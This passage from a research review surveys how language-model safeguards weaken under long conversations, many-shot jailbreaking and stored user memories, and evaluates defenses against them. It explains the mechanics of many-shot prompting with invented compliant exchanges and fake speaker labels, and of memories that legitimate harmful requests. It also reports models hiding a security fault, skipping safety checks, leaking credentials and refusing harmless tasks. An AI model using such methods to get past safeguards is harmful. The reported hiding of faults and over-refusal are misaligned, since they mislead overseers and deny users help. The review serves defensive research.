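Tang and colleagues count every question on which a model has given in so far, so their rates cannot fall. Gemini gave in on 41 of 100 stereotype questions within five turns, on 13 more by turn 10 and on only 8 more in the last fifteen turns. Its resistance was not obviously weakening, although the remaining questions were probably the ones it resisted most firmly. The experiment is good evidence that persistence works on these models, but much weaker evidence that each new push becomes more effective as a conversation grows longer.

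The third explanation, movement away from the default character, fits the therapy and philosophy conversations well. But a model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, though only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. The movement looks more like a response to the current subject than gradual wear, and it can reverse. When Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a broker of insider-trading tips, a series of ordinary how-to questions moved it back toward its default character, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

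The axis also doesn't account for everything that changes in a long session. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back along it after a coding session, the judge's score did not recover. But a short written reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they tried. Unrelated exchanges with the same structure also helped somewhat, so part of the benefit came from interrupting the conversation.

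When models give harmful answers under persistent pressure, the most plausible explanation seems to be their tendency to agree with users, combined with the influence of their earlier concessions. The fading influence of instructions and changes in the model's character probably matter more in some settings than in others. No experiment has yet removed these causes one at a time in the same conversations.

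### Separating length from subject matter

Most long conversations also contain more disclosures, pressure and earlier answers, so comparing early and late replies can't isolate the effect of length. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by adding up to 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of padding to harmful tasks for AI agents. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. GPT-5 kept refusing most of the tasks. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its starting rate according to the main text. The drop did not make Grok more useful for harm, because at that length it could no longer complete harmless tasks either.

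Chats from honest users suggest that both the length and the content of a conversation weaken safeguards. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversation from each of 38 people, then asked models for advice on situations in which the person asking had been in the wrong. When the real chats preceded the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to point out any wrongdoing 12 percentage points more often than with no chats. With unrelated synthetic chats of the same length, the increase was 9 points, so most of the effect did not depend on personal content. Llama 4 Scout's increases were 25 points with real chats and 15 with synthetic ones, after the team excluded many chats that made it produce gibberish. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with the real chats.

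Content had a clear effect of its own in two of the other experiments. Lu and colleagues saw therapy and coding conversations diverge within the same 15 turns, and Ding and colleagues compared real sessions with filler of equal length. In *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen2.5 fell as misleading conversations grew longer, while Phi-4 became more accurate with length in every kind of conversation tested. Length alone can therefore weaken a safeguard, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on the model. (An input packed with examples of compliance is a different case, because there the added length carries the harmful pattern.)

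Tests that score only the first reply miss this weakening. *FIGS* (2026) tested sycophancy over five user turns, and only 6% of the failures that the judge cited were in the first reply, compared with 20% if they had been spread evenly. Salmani and Lewis would have rated all their models at least 85% safe if they had scored only the first reply. A high score on single harmful requests, like the one Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5, does not show how the model would answer the same request an hour into a conversation. Lowering every model's score by a standard amount for length would not help, because some models refuse more as the input grows. Testers would have to make the same request at several points in conversations on different subjects, and again after neutral text of equal length.

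## Filling a long prompt with examples of compliance

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model will probably answer in French, even though nobody told it to translate. The model's weights stay the same, and the effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the input. This is useful because a user can teach a model a new format or an unusual sorting rule in a minute.

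A many-shot attack uses in-context learning to get a model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. The attacker fills a long input with invented exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the question they actually want answered. Unlike a user running Crescendo, the attacker also writes the assistant's replies.

### The 2024 result and its power law

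The attack needs a very long prompt. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) explains that models could read about 4,000 tokens at once at the start of 2023, roughly a long essay, and that by April 2024 some could read a million or more. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tried the attack themselves, using examples written by a model without safety training. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on requests involving violence, deception and similar harms, but 256 worked consistently. In a test of yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Those models are all long out of date, but work on defenses still starts from the pattern the team found.

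Counting successes shows nothing until the attack starts to work, so the team also measured how probable the model found a particular harmful reply. They found that

−E[log P] = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability the model gives to the harmful reply after reading them, log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over many test requests. The left side is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the reply is unlikely and falls toward zero as the reply becomes certain. C sets the starting level, the exponent α sets how fast the value falls as examples are added, and K is the floor it approaches.

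Suppose that α is 0.3, that there is no floor, and that the negative log-likelihood is 4 with four examples in the prompt. Going from 4 to 256 examples multiplies n by 64, and 64^(−0.3) is about 0.29, so the value falls to 29% of its start, or about 1.15. Since P is e raised to minus that value, the probability of the harmful reply rises from about 2% to about 32%. (These numbers are invented, and they suit a one-word reply. Any exact wording of a long answer is very improbable, even when the model is sure to comply in some wording or other.)

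Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. This suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. If so, it would be hard to remove without damaging a useful ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had larger exponents, so they learned the harmful pattern from fewer examples. The examples didn't need to match the topic of the final request. When the team asked for help with deception, examples from a broad mix of other harmful topics worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples only about discrimination failed.

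Without a floor, the power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. A defense can raise the line or flatten it. In the invented case above, raising the starting level by a quarter increases the number of examples the attacker needs to reach the same probability from 256 to about 540. Halving the exponent, with the value at four examples unchanged, increases it to more than 16,000. Ordinary safety training and training on many-shot attacks paired with harmless replies both raised the line without flattening it, so enough extra examples could still get past either defense.

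Changing the prompt worked better in one case. With 205 examples of compliance in the prompt, placing a written warning before and after the input cut the attack success rate on one set of requests from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals at the start only cut it to 54%. The team left studying the warning's effect on ordinary use for later work.

The basic attack also requires developer access, because apps such as ChatGPT and Claude don't let users insert invented assistant turns. An account holder could still put the whole dialogue into a single message with made-up speaker labels. In the team's tests, other labels changed the starting level but barely changed the slope, and they seemed to make the attack somewhat stronger.

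### Whether length or content does the work

Adding examples also makes the input longer, so either the number of examples or the length could be what weakens the safeguards. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects on open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They selected 50 clearly harmful requests and ran each test five times, each time with the examples in a different order.

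They first filled prompts of the same length using collections of 128, 512 and 2,048 examples. The success rate depended mostly on the prompt's length. When they then changed the content, the topic of the examples made little difference. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, or better on the Llama models. On those models, meaningless filler text and a single example repeated hundreds of times also matched or beat a varied set of harmful examples.

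If filler works as well as examples, in-context learning can't be the whole explanation. But the prompts in these experiments also opened with a hostile instruction. When that instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted until the input was close to its maximum length. So the filler may have made the hostile instruction more effective rather than weakening refusal by itself. And when Hadeliya and colleagues added random padding to harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano refused more of them.

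A test on Llama 3.1 8B before its instruction and safety training helps to reconcile the two papers. At that stage, harmful examples made the model more vulnerable and harmless ones didn't, as expected from in-context learning. After the training, harmless examples made it more vulnerable than harmful ones did. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Kim and colleagues also took their harmful examples from public collections, whereas the 2024 team had new ones written. Training most likely taught the model to resist familiar harmful patterns but left a separate weakness to long inputs.

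That second weakness may arise partly because the harmful request becomes a small part of what the model reads. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that work with both images and text and gather information with tools. The models refused less often as tool outputs accumulated after the request. Repeating the original request and image made every tested model more likely to refuse, but some failures remained.

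### Defenses that flatten the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested two defenses on Llama 3.1 8B. The first removes from user messages the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. The second is fine-tuning (further training) on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations, many-shot attacks that end in a proper reply, and a few harmless pattern-learning tasks.

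Two judge models rated the replies given after the longest attack that would fit in the prompt. For most sets, that attack had 48 examples. The table shows the share of replies the judges rated appropriate, with a range where they differed.

| Attack | No defense | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
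| Harmful questions, third set | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Getting the model to insult the user | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Removing the markers flattened the slope for the three sets of harmful questions but not for insults, where it only made the unwanted replies less likely at a given length. Fine-tuning flattened the slope much more, and for three of the four attacks, extra examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely. For the first set of harmful questions, a shallower slope remained, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start working again at roughly 256 examples, about four times as many as this model can read.

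Fine-tuning barely affected ordinary in-context learning. The fine-tuned model did just as well on a task it could only learn from examples in the prompt, and it refused fewer innocent requests than before. Its replies got somewhat worse in long, friendly conversations. When the judges compared replies in real chats side by side, they preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 22%.

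This result contradicts the 2024 finding that training can't flatten the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to including attacks with invented markers in their training data. The length of the training attacks may also explain it. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested with up to thirty, while the later experiment trained on attacks at least as long as those in its tests. A model may resist only attacks of the lengths it was trained on, and the model in the later experiment has a context window of 8,192 tokens. Nobody has yet shown a flat slope over hundreds of examples on a large model.

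### Many examples as temporary fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, propose that reading harmful examples affects a model in much the same way as training on them, but only while the examples remain in the input. Training a personal adapter, by contrast, leaves a lasting change. They tracked the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B for the same harmful request as they added examples. With one example, the state was grouped with those of other harmful requests. It moved steadily away with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 it was grouped with those of harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found something similar in Crescendo conversations, where their probe came to classify a harmful answer as harmless.

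The mathematics starts from ordinary training, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the desired answers more likely. If N examples in the prompt act like one such adjustment, the internal state Z for a request x shifts by approximately

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σᵢ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

Lᵢ is the loss on example i, which is high when the model gives that example's answer a low probability. The gradient ∇Lᵢ lists how much the loss would change with each weight, and ∇Z(x) lists how much the internal state would change. Σᵢ sums over all N examples, and η is the step size. The state moves in the same direction as it would if someone had trained the model on those examples.

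The formula assumes, based on earlier theoretical work, that a prompt acts like a training step. It also divides by N, so it describes an average push. With a fixed step size, it doesn't explain why 256 examples should do more than 16, which is what it was meant to explain. The steady movement in the two small models is better evidence for the idea than the derivation.

The defense is to add one fixed example, a harmful question followed by a refusal, after the user's request. Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has already given the model a strong, narrow habit of refusing, which a single reminder brings back. They tested the defense against automated attacks that did not adapt to it. On one standard set of harmful requests, the many-shot success rate fell from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama, from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen, from 10.2%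 to 4.5% for GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper is inconsistent about how many examples were used to get the rates without the defense. It gives Qwen's rate with 32 examples as 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another, though both are far above 3.5%.

The side effects were small here too. No score on seven tests of general ability and handling long documents fell by more than 0.7 points, and refusals of innocent requests rose by at most 1.6 points. The seven tests don't measure in-context learning directly, and no long history came before the innocent requests.

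The success rate depended heavily on the position of the added example. For Llama, it was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. This is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the theory, which adds the harmful and safe pushes together regardless of their order. Llama also processes text from left to right, so an example placed after the request can influence the reply but can't change the internal state already computed for the request. A simpler explanation is that the last thing a model reads before answering has the most influence, which would also fit the benefit of repeating a request after a long series of tool outputs.

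The same added example cut the success rates of Crescendo and X-Teaming to 0.0% on all four models. Because these attacks had often succeeded before, the test is worth repeating with an adaptive attacker who expects the refusal and can plan for it. With no defense, 10.2% of many-shot attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, compared with 46.0% of Crescendo attacks on the same requests. This suggests that many-shot prompting is no longer the most promising attack on a well-trained model.

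### Whether a model's own history can serve as the examples

A personalized assistant may have real exchanges to draw on. Suppose it has given an adversarial user borderline but permitted help many times, and the user has accepted each answer. If the system places those exchanges in the input when the user asks for something worse, they might work like an attacker's invented examples. Removing fake markers from the user's message would not help, because the provider itself would have added the markers in these exchanges.

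Nobody has tested this with harmful requests, and many products would not supply the examples as full exchanges. *PersistBench* (2026) describes long-term memory as holding short statements about the user. A note that someone likes detailed answers is not an example of the model giving one. Full exchanges are more likely to enter the prompt through a search of past chats, or in systems built to retrieve them.

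In the closest experiment, reported in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a scripted, honest user gave Claude models small coding chores and told them to stop asking for confirmation. In a new session, the model received the full transcript, its own note about the earlier session, or neither. It then faced a task with much higher stakes, such as a large payment, in which it should have checked before acting. With neither, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost always checked. With the transcript, they skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task, and with the note, in 35% to 81%.

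A single past session can therefore change what a model does later, with no hostile user involved. But repeated examples did not always have a strong effect. In another test, the models first spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests, then were given a correct test that had caught a real security fault. Transcripts of those sessions raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 hid the fault from 11% to 45%. For Sonnet 5, the rate was 3% without memory, 1% with transcripts and 82% with its own notes. The notes often turned a request about one job into a general rule, and a judge model rated 93% of the notes about confirmation as broader than what the user had said. For these models, a rule drawn from past sessions was usually more dangerous than the transcripts. The failures were careless actions and hidden faults, so the idea that refusals would weaken in the same way is an inference.

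*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) came closer to the many-shot attack by giving 17 models a forged record of three harmful actions already taken, then a choice of two safe and two harmful next steps. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step in 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 76% of them, or 47% when the options appeared in other orders. Adding one instruction to stay consistent with the history raised the rates for the first three models to between 91% and 98%. When the history was harmless, no model given the same instruction chose a harmful step more than 8% of the time.

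The number of harmful steps in the record also mattered. Under the consistency instruction, one harmful step was enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose harm, while GPT-5.5 chose harm in at most 3% of scenarios after one step and in 76% after two. The strongest models seem able to ignore a bad record unless they are instructed to follow it. A personalization system might give such an instruction if it tells the model to keep to what the user has liked before. No one has tried the experiment with that kind of instruction, and the models in it chose from a list, which is a different task from writing a harmful answer.

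Retrieved history may have a weaker effect than a deliberate attack. A memory system that picks the most similar entries may return eight exchanges, not 256. In the invented case from earlier, going from four examples to eight raises the probability of the harmful reply only from about 2% to about 4%. The past replies would also be permitted ones, since the model refused the other requests. But Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples can be enough to weaken refusal on some models, and a very long harmless history might do so through its length. The decline that Salmani and Lewis saw within single chats might be a case of this, but their experiment can't show whether the model's earlier replies were acting as examples.

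To settle the question, researchers could send a current model the same harmful requests after five kinds of history:

- no history
- full past exchanges in which it gave borderline but permitted help
- those exchanges with each reply replaced by neutral text of the same length
- short notes containing the same facts about the user
- unrelated chats of the same total length

They would then increase the number of exchanges from one to several hundred. If the attack success rate rises with more exchanges only when the real replies are present, the replies are working as examples. If it rises just as much with the notes, the cause is more likely to be the information the model has about the user. If it rises just as much with the unrelated chats, the cause is the length of the prompt.

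## Stored memories that make a harmful request look legitimate

A profile that contains no examples of compliance can still weaken a safeguard if its entries describe someone who might have a good reason to ask. Guo and colleagues, who published their benchmark PS-Bench in July 2026, call this failure intent legitimation. The model uses stored personal context to infer a harmless purpose behind a harmful request, and so treats the request as justified. In their example, a simulated user called Audrey often talks about hiking. A model without memory refuses a harmful request from her, but when its input includes the hiking memories, it takes the same request for a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

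An adversarial user might be able to cause this failure on purpose. Whether a request is harmful often depends on why someone makes it, and a model can only infer the reason from the request and its context. With a personalized assistant, most of that context comes from the user, who can therefore influence what the model infers and how it answers.

The argument is weaker for requests that are dangerous whoever makes them. A model that OpenAI trained to judge the answer instead of the user's presumed intent should also depend less on the inference. Users don't fully control the context either, because the memory mechanism determines what is kept and retrieved. But products such as Claude let users edit entries by hand, which gives them much of that control back.

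### How much a record should count

The six-week locksmith record can be used to work out how much weight a profile deserves. Suppose that the model, going by the question alone, puts the chance that it is talking to a locksmith at 60%, and that everyone else who asks is a burglar. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, is simplest with odds:

odds after the record = odds before × P(record | locksmith) / P(record | burglar)

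P(record | locksmith) is the probability that a real locksmith would have such a record. A 60% chance that the user is a locksmith means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If a real locksmith is ten times as likely as a burglar to have the record, the odds rise to 15, a probability of 15/16, or about 94%.

The factor of ten assumes that burglars mention vans and invoices only by chance. If burglars deliberately create the same record as often as locksmiths create it honestly, the factor is 1 and the model's estimate should stay at 60%.

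In between, the probability depends on how many burglars build the record deliberately. Suppose half of real locksmiths talk about work enough to leave this record, and 5% of burglars would leave one by accident. If one burglar in ten also builds it deliberately, 14.5% of burglars have it, and the probability after reading it is 84%. If half of them build it, 52.5% have it and the probability is 59%, slightly lower than before reading it. A convincing record would then count slightly against the user, because burglars would be more likely than locksmiths to have one. A model that sees only one account can't estimate how many burglars do this, so it can't determine which probability is right.

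The stakes matter too. Let p be the probability that the user is a locksmith, B the benefit of answering a locksmith, and H the harm of answering a burglar. Answering is worthwhile when

p · B > (1 − p) · H

If a request has a 60% chance of being legitimate, helping is justified as long as the potential harm is less than 1.5 times the benefit. At 94%, the limit rises to 15 times the benefit. A model that trusts a forged record would therefore accept up to ten times as much potential harm on evidence that may be worthless. When the potential harm is thousands of times the benefit, even an accurate record shouldn't change a refusal.

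### What ordinary memories did in PS-Bench

PS-Bench tests whether the memories of ordinary people weaken refusals. Guo and colleagues ran the conversation histories of their ten simulated people through five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU), which retrieved three memories for each request. The 750 harmful requests covered eight categories: hate speech, self-harm, medical, financial, abuse, unethical behavior, sexual content and privacy.

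| Model | Success rate without memory | Success rate with memory, across the five systems | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% | 69.0% to 102.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% | 15.8% to 28.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% | 69.3% to 112.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% | 61.6% to 157.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% | 137.9% to 243.7% |

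Memory raised the success rate in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. With memory, the rate was between about 20% and 31% for every model except the small Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o gave 10 to 15 more harmful answers per hundred requests with memory than without it.

Memory affected some categories much more than others. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered only 1 of 100 self-harm requests without memory, but between 20% and 40% with it. GPT-4o's rate for financial requests rose from 5% to between 20% and 26%. For abuse, GPT-4o-mini already answered 52% of requests without memory, and memory made little difference. Results for privacy were mixed, partly because a model can't leak details that its memory doesn't contain. After the team added invented names, addresses and phone numbers to the histories, GPT-4o's rate for privacy requests with A-Mem rose from 7.4% to 26.8%.

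The requests also vary in seriousness. Some concern tax fraud or self-harm, while others concern how to get someone fired or what home address the assistant has on file for the user. Giving a user their own address may be ordinary personalization, so some of the extra successes are probably not dangerous.

The success rate rose with more personal information. With GPT-4o-mini and MemOS, it was 26.4% with one retrieved memory and 31.9% with ten. Adding a description of the user's personality to the usual three memories raised it from 28.7% to 35.4%. Guo and colleagues suggest that detailed memories raise the success rate more than brief, abstract ones. On four of the five models, it rose least with Mem0, which stores more abstract memories, but on GPT-4o it rose least with A-Mem, which stores detailed episodes.

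### Memories that match the request

To find out which memories mattered, the team wrote extra harmless conversations about five themes: irritability, depression, disease, money trouble and loneliness. Guo and colleagues report that the success rate rose mainly in categories that matched the added theme, and stayed level or fell in the others. Retrieval by similarity would help produce this pattern, because it tends to select memories on the same subject as the request.

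A matching theme can't explain the whole effect, though. With LDAgent and the original histories, which had no added theme, GPT-4o's rate for unethical requests rose from 13% to 31%.

Most of these memories should count for little or nothing in a calculation like the one for the locksmith. A love of hiking is hardly evidence of a good reason to ask for something dangerous. Money trouble might make an innocent financial question more likely, but it might also make fraud more tempting. The models seem to treat a memory as evidence of a legitimate purpose just because it concerns the same subject as the request.

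The effect was stronger when the request fitted the user's life. Guo and colleagues had another model write 1,986 short harmful requests of this kind. Without memory, Qwen3-235B answered 11.4% of them and 11.8% of the standard requests. With MemOS, it answered 29.3% of the fitted requests and 23.2% of the standard ones. The rate was 40.8% for Deborah, who has lost close family members and friends and relies on the assistant emotionally, and 15.9% for Evan, who mostly talks about his daily routine.

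The team also looked for intent legitimation in the internal states of Qwen3-8B. They recorded its states for clearly malicious and clearly harmless requests, and found that the two groups lay at opposite ends of the direction along which the states varied most (the first principal component). The benchmark's harmful requests fell near the malicious end when the model had no memory, but moved toward the harmless end when it had memories from A-Mem. Researchers saw similar movements in small models during Crescendo conversations and many-shot attacks.

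This is good evidence that memories change how the model represents a request, but weaker evidence that the model has inferred a better intent, because any harmless text in the input might have a similar effect. The team compared requests with and without memories but did not report a test with unrelated text of the same length.

All the memories in PS-Bench were truthful and benign. They described the hobbies and worries of invented people, and neither the user nor an outsider planting entries had shaped them to justify a later request. The benchmark therefore measures a failure that can happen by accident. The inference that an adversarial user could cause it deliberately is plausible, because someone who knows what they will ask can supply memories that match. However, the memory system might discard those details, or the model might treat a history that fits too well as a warning sign.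 Zhang and colleagues tested hostile memory-building directly, and their results support the inference, because average success was several times higher with memory than without it.

### A reminder that may be general caution

Guo and colleagues also tested a defense on GPT-4o-mini. Before the model answers, the system looks for retrieved memories that might make the request seem acceptable. It then adds a short reminder that personal information must not justify unsafe help, without removing the memories.

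| Memory system | Success rate without memory | With memory | With memory and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 23.1% | 28.7% | 19.6% |
| MemU | 23.1% | 28.5% | 19.4% |
| A-Mem | 23.1% | 29.7% | 24.1% |

The reminder cut the success rate by about 27% on average, and Guo and colleagues conclude that intent legitimation is a major source of the lost safety. But with MemOS and MemU, the rate fell below the roughly 23.1% expected if the reminder had only canceled the influence of the memories. The reminder apparently also prevented harmful answers that the model would have given without any memories.

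The results by category support the same conclusion. With MemOS, memory had slightly lowered the success rate for abuse requests, from 52.0% to 47.2%, yet the reminder cut it further, to 37.8%. For financial requests, memory had nearly tripled the rate, from 6.0% to 17.8%, and the reminder brought it down only to 10.5%. A defense aimed specifically at intent legitimation should have helped most where memory had raised the success rate most.

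Requests written to fit each person succeeded less often against A-Mem with the reminder than against the model without memory, for all ten people. Deborah's rate on GPT-4o-mini was 43.4% without memory, 52.6% with memory and 15.3% with both memory and the reminder.

The instructions for writing the reminder help explain these results. They require a refusal first on a broad range of sensitive subjects, including expressions of distress and hopelessness, and the check for risky memories is heavily biased toward flagging them. The reminder is probably more of a general caution than a correction for personal context. It resembles the written warning that worked well against many-shot attacks.

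General caution can still be a useful safeguard, but its success doesn't show how much of the original rise came from intent legitimation. Caution could also harm a grieving user who mentions feeling hopeless if the assistant begins by refusing to engage. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to try the reminder on a model without memory and measure how often it causes refusals of innocent requests. Guo and colleagues reported neither test.

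The study tested whether the system could still answer questions about a user's past. Scores changed little with MemOS and MemU, but with A-Mem, a measure of overlap with the correct answers fell from 30.0 to 21.2 out of 100 according to the detailed results, or to 24.4 according to the main table.

### Agreement with what the profile contains

Models can also rely too heavily on a profile when a request is harmless. *PersistBench*, from February 2026, tests this with questions that need an objective answer. The simulated user's profile contains a belief, an identity or a claim to expertise, and the model fails if it wrongly defers to that entry. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97.8%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 59.0%, compared with 83.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 87.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Rates were substantially lower without memory, which suggests that memory amplifies a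 tendency the models already have.

The benchmark overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use. Its designers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the ones that also made other models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any answer was bad. Under that rule, a model with an independent 72% chance of a bad answer each time would have a failure rate of 97.8%.

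The *PersistBench* questions closest to the locksmith case test whether a model defers to a user's claimed expertise. Models failed 92.0% of these on average. A model that defers to an unverified credential on a factual question may also give the credential some weight when a request is dangerous. But *PersistBench* has no harmful requests backed by claimed expertise, and refusal training might hold up better than accuracy does.

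In one test, a separate model selected only the memories relevant to the question and gave them to the main model. Failures in which an unrelated part of the user's life leaked into the answer fell from 50% to 31%, but agreement failures hardly changed. They may have persisted because the misleading memories were relevant to the question, as the matching themes were in PS-Bench.

A strict similarity threshold cut agreement failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Automatically tuned instructions were a better compromise. They told the model to judge each memory's relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts.

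Newer work tries to keep useful memories. *Memadapter* (2026) reports substantially fewer agreement failures with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for every memory system tested, although the effect on helpful memory varied. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) measures both whether a model follows memories when it shouldn't and whether it uses valid ones when it should, so a method can't score well just by ignoring the profile.

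### Violations as memories accumulate

Guo and colleagues warn that a permissive answer could itself enter memory and make the next one more likely, but they did not test this. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, May 2026) measured whether violations become more common as ordinary history accumulates, with no attacker involved.

The researchers ran an email assistant on messages from Enron, an energy company then approaching collapse. Violations rose both with and without memory as the emails became more sensitive, so counting violations over time could not isolate the effect of memory. To measure that effect separately, the researchers saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 harmless requests.

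They counted a violation as memory-induced only if it met three conditions:

- The answer with memory was unsafe.
- The answer to the same request without memory was safe.
- The unsafe content could have come from a retrieved memory.

The team tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on simulated work for a medical practice and a university registrar. The rate of memory-induced violations generally rose as the history grew. In the two simulated workplaces, it reached about 30% to 50% for designs that search widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favors recent exchanges. Most of the upward trend remained when the history was shuffled, which suggests that the accumulated content matters more than its order.

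These rates don't show how common violations would be in normal use, because the researchers chose test requests that had already caused trouble with at least one memory design. Their judge also overcounted violations. In an audit, human reviewers confirmed 81 of the 161 it had labeled as memory-induced. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that false alarms raise the rates equally at every length and so can't create the trend. This is probably right for most false alarms, but one type, mistaking a person's own data for someone else's, could become more common as a memory fills with personal data.

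A second experiment did not use the judge. The team tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which AI agents work with the files and programs on a user's computer. They planted recognizable passwords and other credentials in the files, gave the agents 20 realistic developer tasks, and filled the agents' memories with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated routine work. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed the credentials more often as memory grew. GPT-5.4's exposure rate leveled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase. No agent flagged the unsafe behavior.

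The violations in both experiments were mostly leaks and unauthorized commitments, such as revealing one patient's treatment to another. They weren't answers to harmful requests, so the study doesn't show that a growing profile makes a model more willing to help with such requests. The closest evidence for that is the increase in PS-Bench when the system retrieved ten memories instead of one. Researchers could test it directly by making harmful requests with the same series of saved memories.

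*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) presents a benchmark for a related risk in personal agents. It tests whether everyday conversations with no attack instruction gradually move an agent's stored state away from what the user intended and change its later security-related behavior.

### When personal context makes a model more cautious

Personal information can also make a model refuse more. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, March 2026) tested eight models on 176 harmful tasks that required tools, and on harmless counterparts. Each task came with no personal information, with a short bio of a project coordinator who likes movies and travel, or with that bio plus a sentence disclosing a mental health condition. A harm score measured how fully the model completed each harmful task.

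Disclosure generally moved harmful compliance down and refusals up, including refusals of harmless tasks. The table gives some of the clearer changes.

| Model and measure | No bio | Bio | Bio and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2, harm score | 38.9% | 32.1% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, harm score | 51.8% | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmless tasks refused | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
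| Claude Opus 4.5, harmless tasks refused | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmful tasks refused | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

The bio alone accounts for much of the change. After Yildirim corrected for multiple comparisons, adding the disclosure to the bio had no statistically significant effect on harmful or harmless tasks for any model. It is therefore unclear from the study how much of the extra caution comes from mental health in particular.

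Some models' caution was also easy to overcome. When Yildirim added a standard adversarial instruction, DeepSeek 3.2 refused none of the harmful tasks, regardless of what user information it was given. Under the same attack, Gemini 3 Pro's harm score rose from 22.8% without a user bio to 28.0% with one.

Personal context had the opposite effect in PS-Bench, which may be because the two experiments chose that context differently. Yildirim used the same unrelated bio for every task, while PS-Bench's memory systems searched for entries related to each request. An unrelated bio gives a model no reason to see a harmful task as legitimate. But the experiments also used different models and tasks, and Yildirim put the bio directly in the prompt rather than in a stored memory. Testing both kinds of context on the same requests would show whether the effect depends on how closely the context matches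 the request.

The extra caution can affect mostly honest users. For Claude Opus 4.5, the bio and disclosure together raised refusals of harmful tasks by about 1 percentage point and refusals of harmless tasks by 18. If profiles could only make a model more cautious, a burglar would gain nothing by falsely claiming to be a locksmith, but someone who mentions an illness might get less help with ordinary tasks.

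## Training a personal adapter on a user's own data

While a profile consists of written entries, a personal adapter stores a user's past behavior in trained weights. An adversarial user might therefore try to supply data that trains the model to stop refusing requests, and the effect would carry over from one conversation to the next.

### How low-rank adaptation works

A language model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices, and each layer multiplies its internal state by several of them. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common way to build an adapter, leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

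W = W₀ + BA

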